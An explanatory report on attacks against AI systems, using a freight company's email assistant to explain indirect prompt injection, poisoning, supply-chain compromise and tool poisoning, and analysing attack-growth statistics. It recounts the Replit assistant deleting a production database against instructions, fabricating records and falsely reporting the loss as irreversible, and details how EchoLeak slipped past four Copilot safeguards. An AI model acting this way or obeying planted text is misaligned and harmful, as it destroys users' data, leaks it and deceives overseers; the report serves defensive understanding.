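# Security attacks on AI systems: how they work, how fast they grow, and how defence can be enforced

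## What counts as an attack on an AI system?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that makes the system do something its developer, operator or user did not authorise, stops it from working, or takes something from it that they meant to keep. Besides the model, an AI system includes the software around it, the data that went into it, the tools it can use, and the accounts and machines it runs on. Attackers have found ways in through all of these. Adversarial machine learning is the research field that studies attacks specific to machine learning, which exploit its dependence on statistics and data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports a count of more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. It also reports that such attacks work under real-world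 conditions and have grown steadily in sophistication and impact.

### The parts of the system

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned in training, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

Chatbots run on large language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the sequence, and repeats. The text it can take into account at once is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text in tokens. The model uses only the context and the weights set during training to compute the next token.

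Suppose a freight company gives its staff an email assistant. Rather than training its own model, the company pays a developer for access to one through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send requests to a model and receive its output. Each request includes a secret key so that the developer knows whom to bill. When a clerk types "summarise this morning's mail and answer anything routine", the company's software assembles a text that starts with the system prompt, followed by a list of available tools and the clerk's request. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the company wrote and the clerk never sees, such as not to send bank details to outsiders.

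The model first outputs a short piece of text that requests the tool for fetching mail. The software runs that tool, adds the messages to the context and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats until the replies are sent and the clerk has a summary. A model that can take actions through tools in this way is an agent. The model and the mailbox need a shared format to exchange requests and results. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become a common choice, according to *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, Help Net Security's summary of a 2026 study by Cisco, which sells security products. The freight company's MCP server is a small program between the assistant and the mailbox. It gives the assistant a list of operations, such as "search" and "send", and carries out the ones the assistant requests.

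When the model writes its summary, the company's instructions, the clerk's request and the text of emails from forty strangers are all in one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for a name or an address.

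### Where an attacker can reach the assistant

The cheapest way in is to send the clerk an email. If its text contains instructions written for the assistant, this is indirect prompt injection: instructions planted in content an AI system will read, so that it serves the attacker and not its user. Researchers have shown a range of results, which Vassilev and colleagues collect. An injected message can make a mail assistant forward certain emails to the attacker's inbox, or send copies of the malicious message to everyone in the user's contact list, so that it spreads as a worm. Other injections produce false summaries, or order up a long pointless task so that the real request never gets done. The attacker needs no password and no access to the company's network. (How the planted text wins out over the company's own instructions is the subject of a later section.)

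The assistant also runs on packages, pieces of software that strangers publish and companies download, often automatically. A supply-chain attack compromises a package, tool, model file or supplier that the target already trusts. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which summarises a 2026 study by the security community OWASP, describes a case that fits the email assistant almost exactly. The publisher of an MCP server called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions, then added one line of code that sent data out. Cisco's study describes what appears to be the same incident, a fake email integration that copied outgoing messages to an attacker's address. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent programs use to talk to models, was available on the public Python index for about three hours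 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The number of victims may differ from the number of downloads, but the figure gives an idea of how far an attack through one popular package can reach.

Attackers can also work through training data, though this is slower. Developers gather more text from the open web than anyone can read, and in data poisoning an attacker plants material in it so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change their content. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on. Cisco's study cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor while general performance stayed the same. At the freight company, a phrase in a customer's email might trigger a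 wrong summary. Ordinary testing would probably miss this because testers do not know the phrase.

Anyone who can type to the assistant can try direct prompt injection, which is user input written to make a model disobey its developer's or operator's instructions. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, in a stated test, in which the attacker reaches the goal. In Cisco's tests on eight models with public weights, attacks spread over several turns of conversation had success rates of up to 92 percent, a figure that applies only to those models and prompts. Some attackers want the system prompt, which may hold business rules or instructions that took a lot of work to write. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60 percent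 of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

A rival can also use the same interface to copy a model's abilities. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, and this report calls it illicit when the owner of the copied model forbids it. With enough answers, a rival can train a cheaper imitation without access to the weights. Reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, are more useful for this than bare answers because they contain the working as well as the result. The model developer bears the loss, and the freight company might never notice that somebody had used its account this way.

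The last kind of attack is plain theft. With the company's API key, an attacker can run a model at the company's expense. With the password to the mail connector, the attacker can read the mailbox directly, without tricking a model. The most valuable target is the model's weights, which are stored on the developer's machines. A thief who took them could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it so that it no longer refuses anything.

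The party harmed by an attack is often not the one that could have prevented it. The freight company can guard its keys and limit what its assistant may send. But it cannot inspect the training data, and in practice it relies on volunteers and small firms for most of its software packages. This is one reason defence raises legal as well as engineering questions.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and failures without an attacker

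News reports and statistics about "AI attacks" group several kinds of event together. If someone plants an email that makes an AI assistant leak a contract, they have attacked an AI system. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing fake invoice and sends it to a clerk, the target is the clerk, not the chatbot. If an AI assistant misreads a request and deletes a year of correspondence, there is no attacker.

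In most of the state activity in Cisco's study, attackers used AI as a tool. North Korean operators created deepfake job applicants to get remote work, Russian operators built language models into malware, and Iranian groups used AI for phishing. None of this requires a weakness in an AI system, so a count of such cases is weak evidence of how safe the email assistant is.

A single incident can fall into more than one category. A China-linked group reportedly automated 80 to 90 percent of an attack chain by jailbreaking an AI coding assistant and setting it to look for vulnerabilities and write exploits. The jailbreak was an attack on the assistant, which the group then used to break into other organisations' systems. The jailbreak fits NIST's category of "misuse enablement", in which the attacker aims to get round the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

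The standard example of an AI system failing without an attacker is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database in 2025 despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It then made up thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could undo the deletion. According to Help Net Security's summary, OWASP's study concludes that safety and security should not sit in separate teams, because an attacker could use prompt injection to exploit the same permissions that allowed this accident, and containing such accidents also contains such attacks.

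For agents with broad permissions, this seems right. If the email assistant cannot delete mail without the clerk's approval, it matters less whether a bug or a criminal prompted the attempt. But the argument does not cover the whole field, because tighter permissions do nothing against distillation, stolen weights, or a model that gives a user dangerous advice, which requires no tools. How far security measures could replace regulation of the models themselves depends a good deal on how much falls outside this overlap.

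### Who attacks

Pranksters want a screenshot of a company's assistant swearing at a customer, and need only a chat box and some patience. Criminals want money, so they value a mailbox full of invoices or a working API key, which they can use or sell. Competitors want the customer list, or abilities that were expensive for someone else to develop. States can plant a person inside a developer or work on one target for years, and may find the weights of a leading model, or the correspondence of a company that ships military goods, worth the effort. Much of the published record comes from researchers who break systems to report the flaws, so it shows which attacks are possible rather than what criminals usually do.

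Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they control and how much they know, rather than by who they are. For generative AI, they list control of the training data, of the model's parameters, and of resources the model reads while running, such as web pages, as well as query access, which is the ability to send requests. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. This classification is more useful to a defender than a list of who might attack, because a teenager and an intelligence service that both email the clerk have the same access to the assistant.

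### The public taxonomies

NIST's taxonomy is meant to give researchers, standards bodies and companies a shared vocabulary for attacks, and it has no legal force. It treats predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) separately from generative AI, and groups attacks by whether the attacker wants to break availability, integrity or privacy, or to enable misuse. It excludes ordinary cyberattacks on the platform and failures that nobody provoked. By that standard, stealing the freight company's API key is not an adversarial machine learning attack, even though it costs the company money.

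The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) writes for people who build and defend applications and need to know where to begin. Its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks for agents. The right-hand column below applies each risk to the email assistant.

| OWASP's entry | In the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A hidden line in a supplier's email makes it forward the inbox to a stranger |
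| Tool misuse | It uses its permitted delete function to wipe a shared folder |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A leaked credential lets an attacker act through it as the finance director |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the mail connector copies outgoing messages |
| Unexpected code execution | It runs a script that came in an attachment |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about new bank details stays in its saved memory for weeks |
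| Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from the booking agent sets off a payment |
| Cascading failures | One wrong delivery date passes into booking, invoicing and customs |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades the clerk to approve a fraudulent transfer |
| Rogue agents | With nobody attacking, it deletes mail and reports that it did not |

Prompt injection has no entry of its own because it is a means to many of the listed risks. OWASP's later study maps it to six of the ten. The last entry covers the Replit case, so OWASP's scope is wider than NIST's and includes malfunction. A companion list covers language-model applications in general. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of that list in September 2026 and says its contributors tested the rankings against thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", which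 means that an application has more power to act than its job requires, now ranks third, according to an executive at Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. Vendors of such products sponsor the project.

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, which describes attacks from the intruder's side for defenders who rehearse attacks or reconstruct past ones. A tactic in ATLAS is an adversary's goal at some stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The data file of MITRE ATLAS (2026) defines sixteen tactics. Someone after the freight company's mail might start with reconnaissance, reading the company's technical blog to learn which model it uses, and go on to initial access, credential access and exfiltration, the removal of the stolen data. Several of these stages also occur in ordinary computer break-ins, and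 ATLAS links them to MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks. ATLAS therefore covers the stolen key that NIST leaves out, but not the Replit deletion, because every tactic presupposes an adversary.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. For example, collecting a target's publicly available models and datasets is Realized, while mining its technical blogs for clues is only Feasible. One incident is enough for the top grade, so the grade doesn't show how often a technique occurs. The size of the catalogue doesn't show this either, because it can grow as easily from more people recording attacks as from more people carrying them out. *MITRE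 ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one collaboration with banks, technology companies and other members helped develop or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies.

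## How fast are the attacks growing?

Attempts to attack AI systems through planted text are probably becoming more common. The evidence cannot support an annual growth rate, because it covers periods of only two or three months, comes mostly from companies that sell AI systems or security products, and counts attempts rather than successes. There is firmer evidence that intruders who use AI can get from a stolen credential to control of a company's systems within hours. In most of those break-ins, though, AI was the attackers' tool rather than their target.

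### How to read an attack count

Suppose the freight company's mail filter flags 40 messages as prompt injections in March and 80 in May. Attackers may have doubled their efforts, but it is also possible that the company received twice as much mail, that the filter's maker released an update that catches more, or that one sender mailed the same text 40 times. The filter could also have flagged a newsletter that quotes prompt injections to teach staff what they look like. To tell these explanations apart, the company would need to know how many messages the filter scanned, whether the filter had changed, and how many different senders and wordings there were, and someone would have to read the flagged messages.

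Even eighty genuine attempts might do no harm. A planted instruction works only if an AI system reads it, follows it instead of the user's request, and has a tool that can carry it out. A detection shows that the text was present, but if the filter blocked the message, the attack failed. Detection counts also omit successful attacks that filters missed, so they can understate the number of successful attacks as well as overstate it.

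Repeated attacks can badly distort a count. An automated red team, a program that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can produce thousands of successful prompt injections. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research suggesting that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. In that research, training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack.

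### Injections on the public web

In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites that releases monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The researchers first searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were false positives, because research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each match belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results.

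Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted to add context to AI summaries, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over its rivals. One site lured AI readers to a page that streamed endless text. Google's researchers classed attempts to steal or destroy data as "malicious", including commands to delete every file on the user's machine. These were mostly crude, and many seemed to be experiments by individual site owners. The researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. When they scanned several versions of the archive, they found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

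The post gives no absolute numbers, so the 32 percent could mean a few dozen new cases or several thousand. It also does not say whether the researchers adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which matters because one snapshot can be 50 percent larger than another. The malicious category also differs between sources. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* includes search manipulation in it, but Google's own headings do not.

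*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. It found 27,860 matches, and 12,075 of them remained after a check that combined grouping rules with manual inspection. These were on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million.

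The study's headline figure of 15,387 injections includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The team searched both for the same phrases, so those results can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The web scan's count is a lower bound because it misses unusual wordings, other languages, text inside images, and pages that show the injection only to AI visitors.

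Most of the 15,387 have little to do with crime. An injection can have several purposes, so the categories overlap:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce garbage, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors as AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
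| Run a destructive or other unauthorised command | 157 | 24 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

It is debatable whether a website that tells AI crawlers not to train on its text is attacking anyone, since its owner may see the crawler as the intruder. The last two rows come closest to Google's malicious category, and together cover 170 injections on at most 34 hosts. If Google's category was similar in size, one or two dozen new websites could account for the whole 32 percent increase.

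Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. Suppose a scan found 87 unrelated cases in November and 115 in February, a rise of 28, or 32 percent. The difference between two such counts typically varies by chance by about the square root of their sum, here 14, so this rise would only just pass the usual test for statistical significance. The same percentage rise from a smaller count would fail. In practice, the cases are often related. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of all the injections, and that one template appeared on 1,463 pages of only two hosts. A single site owner can therefore change the total by more than a thousand by editing a page template.

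To test whether the injections worked, the team took 100 with different wordings and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent. In six of those runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it. Small models followed the instruction 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. When the models received the raw server response, the rate was 0.2 percent, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model.

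These models had no tools, and obeying could mean something as harmless as answering in German. An agent with access to a mailbox might obey more or less often. Still, the results show that the number of injections can be very different from the number that succeed. A low success rate can still matter if many agents read the same page. If agents read a page ten thousand times a day, an instruction that works 1 percent of the time would work about a hundred times a day. Neither scan measured readership, but Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular websites, so the typical agent probably encounters fewer of them than a count of pages suggests.

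The security company Forcepoint looked for live attacks rather than estimating how common they are. Help Net Security describes one page Forcepoint found, which contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for agents able to make payments. Forcepoint read the reuse of templates across several domains as a sign of organised tooling, although neither it nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint's search produced ten verified cases, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). These cases show that criminals have tried the technique, but there are too few to establish a trend.

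### Detections in companies' traffic

Check Point sells products that inspect what companies send to AI systems. Its research arm, Check Point Research, reports that detections of long malicious payloads (the text that carries an attack) rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026. According to the report's July summary, these detections approached 1 percent of the prompts it observed in May, which implies about 0.2 percent in March. The rate for short payloads stayed broadly stable.

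The underlying chart shows a monthly median detection rate. It doesn't show how many prompts or customers the data covers, or whether the median is taken across customers, days or something else. The chart starts in January, but the fivefold figure is measured from March, and a different starting month would give a different multiple.

Check Point Research infers that many of the payloads were indirect injections because they were long, and prompts get long when agents read web pages and documents. The report calls the pattern "consistent with" indirect injection becoming an operational threat. On the page that advertises the report, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, Check Point instead writes "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". The company measured how often its product flagged long prompts, and its chart doesn't separate indirect injections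 from other long inputs.

Attackers may well have become more active, but Check Point Research notes that customers were also changing what they fed to their AI systems. That change alone could have raised the detection rate. A long document gives a filter more chances to find a suspicious phrase, and some documents merely discuss prompt injection. Even a small error rate matters when fewer than 1 percent of prompts are flagged. If a filter wrongly flags one long prompt in 200, a million such prompts will produce 5,000 false alarms, or half of all detections at a 1 percent detection rate. A constant error rate would not explain a fivefold rise, but a shift towards documents that confuse the filter could explain part of it. In the academic study, only 43 percent of the phrase matches in Common Crawl were real injections. Check Point's filter is presumably better than a phrase search, but the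 company gives no error rate alongside the chart.

### What a few months can say about a year

Annual rates extrapolated from these figures are sensitive to errors in the quarterly rate. If the malicious category in Google's scan kept growing by 32 percent every three months, it would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). At 10 percent a quarter, it would grow to about 1.5 times its size in a year, and at 50 percent, to about 5 times.

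The same calculation does not work for Check Point's figure, because the figure is a share of prompts and cannot exceed 100 percent. Starting from about 1 percent in May, fivefold growth every two months would give 5 percent in July, 25 percent in September and 125 percent in November. Over a full year, the share would grow by a factor of 5⁶, or 15,625. If the period is three months, as the advertisement describes the same chart, the annual factor is 5⁴, or 625. That is 25 times smaller but still impossible.

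The best evidence for growth over a full year comes from archived web pages. Khodayari and colleagues took the 9,676 pages with injections in the October 2025 crawl and checked earlier versions in the Internet Archive. At least 5,672 already had an injection a year before. The total at that time was probably higher, because some other pages will have removed their injections before October 2025. The number of pages with injections on this part of the web therefore grew by at most about 70 percent over the year. At least 8,600 of the pages had an injection three months before the crawl, which limits growth in the last quarter to about 13 percent.

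This is compatible with Google's 32 percent figure. Google's period began a month later and covered only the malicious category, which may be growing faster than the rest. Khodayari and colleagues take Google's result as a sign that injections may have become more common after their scan. But their own data don't support the idea that prompt injections on the web had been tripling every year.

Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier is a safer way to measure growth than compounding a short-term rise. According to CIO&Leader's *Are your GenAI prompts leaking company secrets?*, Check Point counted an average of 2,086 cyberattacks of all kinds per organisation per week in February 2026, up 9.6 percent from February 2025. Most of these are unrelated to AI systems, and an attack type that barely existed two years ago can grow much faster and still be a small part of the total.

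### Other figures

The newest count covers July to October 2026 and comes from Ox Security, another vendor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the company analysed 542,207 open-source components and found prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in the tools an agent uses) in 22 percent of flagged MCP servers and 26 percent of flagged agent skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. Because these are shares of components that already looked suspicious, they can help a defender decide what to look for in a suspicious server, but they don't measure the risk of installing an ordinary one. They also don't measure growth, because there is no earlier survey by the same method to compare them with.

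GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet scanning, counted around 91,000 attack sessions against language-model deployments in a single quarter, according to Check Point Research. That is about a thousand a day, but one automated scanner can open thousands of sessions, and a session that probes a system does not necessarily break into it. Check Point also reports that high-risk prompts doubled from 2 to 4 percent in a year, but that figure concerns sensitive data that companies expose through their own use of AI, which requires no attacker.

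Some of the trade press is more cautious. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP's latest list for language-model applications still puts prompt injection first. Such a ranking can reflect how much damage an attack could do as well as how often it happens, so prompt injection can rank first even if incidents are few. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way, which suggests that more attacks are coming. Google's researchers also expect growth, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and AI is making attacks cheaper to run. Their forecast is reasonable and does not depend on the 32 percent figure.

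(Distillation campaigns, which attackers run through a model's ordinary interface, leave different traces, and the section on copying a model's abilities deals with their growth.)

### How fast a single attack runs

The best evidence on speed comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic develops the Claude models and can see what its users ask of them, so it can follow some intrusions from the attacker's side.

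Several attacks involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one case, the attackers went from first access at an enterprise software company to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they started with one developer's stolen access token, which is data that proves a user has logged in, and had full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. An affiliate that broke into a software provider extracted more than 2,100 sets of such tokens, belonging to over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

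The attackers used familiar methods, namely stolen credentials, phishing and outdated software. AI agents could explore an unfamiliar network and write and try scripts for it without waiting for a person who understood the system, and they could work on many victims at once. One French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen API keys, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and got into at least 14. According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Defences that rely on recognising known malware delay such a group for less time.

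People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the degree of automation is a poor predictor of how much damage an attack does.

These cases also don't show how much faster attacks have become. Anthropic says that such campaigns would previously have required teams of skilled people, which is plausible, but it gives no timings for comparable attacks without AI. It also describes the cases as its most notable ones rather than typical misuse, and it sees only attackers who use its own models. An AI developer has reasons to publish such cases because they show its monitoring at work, though they also show criminals getting results with its product. The three-hour case is still informative for defenders, because a company that reviews security alerts the next morning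 would have lost control of its cloud overnight.

One of the operations mainly targeted AI systems. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing environment processed, and the environment exposed the credentials it held, including API keys for several providers. In a follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure, the attacker targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and, according to Anthropic, never got it. An analyst could count this campaign as roughly thirty attacks, or as one attacker using one technique.

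## How does planted text take over an AI agent?

Indirect prompt injection works because a language model processes its instructions and the content it reads in the same way. Planted text that resembles a legitimate request can lead the model to generate a tool call, which the surrounding software then runs with the user's permissions.

### From an email to an action

Suppose a stranger emails the freight company a routine question about a shipment and adds a paragraph below it in white text on a white background. A person sees only the question, but the assistant's software extracts text of any colour, so the model receives both. The hidden paragraph claims that the company's auditors need last month's invoices and gives an address to send them to.

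The planted text has no effect until the clerk asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The software then fetches the messages and adds them to the context, after the company's system prompt and the clerk's request. Developers mark where the system prompt ends and where a tool's output begins, and they train the model to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned to respond to them. Nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in an email from influencing the next token as strongly as a sentence from the clerk.

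The planted paragraph can work without contradicting the system prompt. The company told the assistant not to send bank details to outsiders, so the attacker describes the recipients as auditors the company hired. The clerk has also asked the assistant to "answer anything routine", and many of the forty emails contain requests the assistant should carry out, such as a customer asking for a copy of an invoice. The model has to judge which requests the clerk would approve of using only the text, some of which the attacker wrote.

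If the model gets this wrong, it outputs a request for the "send" tool. The software checks that the request is well formed and that the clerk's account may send mail. Both checks pass, so the software sends the invoices, and the log shows an ordinary message from the clerk's account.

How often a model obeys planted text depends on the model, the wording and chance. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", sees a "very good chance" that a model will obey a web page that tells it to email out private data (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Khodayari and colleagues measured a far lower rate, but they tested models without tools. An attacker who wants one company's invoices can also test different wordings on a similar assistant first.

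An attacker who sends many emails may succeed even if each one rarely works. If each email had an independent 2 percent chance of working, fifty emails would give a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real attempts are not independent, because wording that fails once will often fail again, so an attacker would have to vary the text to get near 64 percent.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

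Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the freight company's website has a box for tracking numbers, and a careless programmer wrote the site so that it pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a database command. With the right punctuation, a visitor can end the tracking number early and add their own command. The database runs it because the whole input arrives as a single string, with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote.

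Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a blank where the tracking number belongs, and the database works out the command's structure before filling in the blank. If a visitor types an SQL command into the box, the database treats it as a tracking number and searches for a matching shipment.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text, and NIST's taxonomy makes the same comparison. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison misleads experienced engineers. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is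 only ever 'next token'". Engineers can train a model to put the user's instructions first, or highlight which passages are data, but he thinks these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection can be.

Willison and David C agree about the cause, but David C worries that the name will lead engineers to believe that a proper fix exists and that they can stop thinking about the problem once they install it. He would rather they thought of a "confused deputy", a program with broad powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into using them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can do anything they could do with direct access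 to its tools. In the email assistant's case, the attacker could read and send mail as the clerk.

The argument applies only to the model and leaves open how much protection the surrounding software can provide. David C recommends ordinary, rule-based safeguards that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. (The next section covers how well these and other defences work.) He also fears that as companies add language models to most kinds of application, they will face a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when much of the web depended on SQL and few sites had protection.

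### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison's rule for users is that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Mailbox access alone is enough for the email assistant to meet all three conditions. It can read years of invoices and contracts, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail.

The company could try to remove one of them. Without private data the assistant would be useless. Limiting it to messages from colleagues would help, but colleagues forward mail from customers. The obvious choice is to take away the "send" tool, so that the assistant writes drafts and the clerk sends them, but the assistant might still leak invoices through the window that displays its summaries. Willison counts anything that can make a web request as a way out, including loading a picture. A program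 loads a picture by contacting the address where it is stored, and that address can have stolen data written into it. The owner of the server can then read the data in the server's log. A link leaks data the same way once somebody clicks it.

Users can also create the combination by accident. Willison complains that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. One connector might read the company's contracts, another might read the feedback form on its website, and a third might post to a public discussion board. Each vendor could have built its own connector carefully without knowing about the other two. A single connector can be enough. In an exploit against GitHub's official MCP server, the agent could read public issues (problem reports that anyone can file), read private code repositories and publish proposed changes. An attacker could file an issue with planted instructions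 and collect the private code from the changes the agent published.

Willison also lists fourteen exploits of this kind between April 2023 and February 2025 against other products, including ChatGPT, Slack, Amazon Q and Grok. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This protects the data but does not stop the model from following planted text, so the next feature that can contact an outside server may let data out again.

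The three conditions apply only to theft. An assistant with no way to send anything out could still delete a shared folder or put a false account number into a payment draft. That kind of attack would need only untrusted content and a tool that can do damage.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of theft through planted text is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

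*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a forerunner, a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email led the assistant to search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

EchoLeak needed no click. When a user asks Copilot a question, the software searches the user's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An email from outside can be among the results. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how the attack got past four safeguards:

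1. Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming content to catch prompt injections. The researchers phrased their email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. The email also told Copilot not to mention it in the answer.
2. Copilot could not send mail by itself, so the planted text had it put confidential data into the address of a link in its answer. A filter removed outside links, but only those in the usual notation. The researchers used a less common one.
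3. A link still needs a click. The researchers therefore had Copilot produce an image in place of the link, because the program that displays the answer loads images automatically.
4. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains. One approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the researchers' server.

Only the first of these safeguards depended on interpreting the meaning of a text. The others were conventional web security measures, and each blocked the case its designers had probably anticipated but missed a variant. Microsoft could close such gaps without making the model better at recognising planted instructions. It finished a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

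Although the attack is called "zero-click", the victim still had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. This was normal use of the product, and the victim had no reason to suspect anything.

EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known victims. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but such evidence might be hard to find, since Reddy and Gujral note that the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. They also call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. That is hard to reconcile with Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), which treats it as an extended variant of attacks on a dozen earlier products. The researchers who found EchoLeak made the narrower claim that it was the first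 zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

Later in 2025, according to Willison, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the same kind of attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The researchers hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page disguised as a technical guide. The agent read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and used its own browser to send them to a malicious site.

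### Poisoned tool descriptions

In EchoLeak the planted text came in with the user's mail, but it can also come in through a tool's description. The tool's publisher writes this description, which is the agent's only source of information about what the tool does. When the freight company connects a new MCP server, its software copies the tool descriptions into the model's context. Normal descriptions contain instructions, such as to give dates in a certain format, so the model has good reason to follow the instructions in them.

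In April 2025, the Swiss security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how a publisher could abuse this, and named the technique tool poisoning. Its researchers built a tool and described it as adding two numbers. In the same description, they told the agent to read private files on the user's computer, including login keys, and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. The user saw a short request to approve an addition. Once the user agreed, the agent sent the keys to the tool's publisher in what looked like a normal call.

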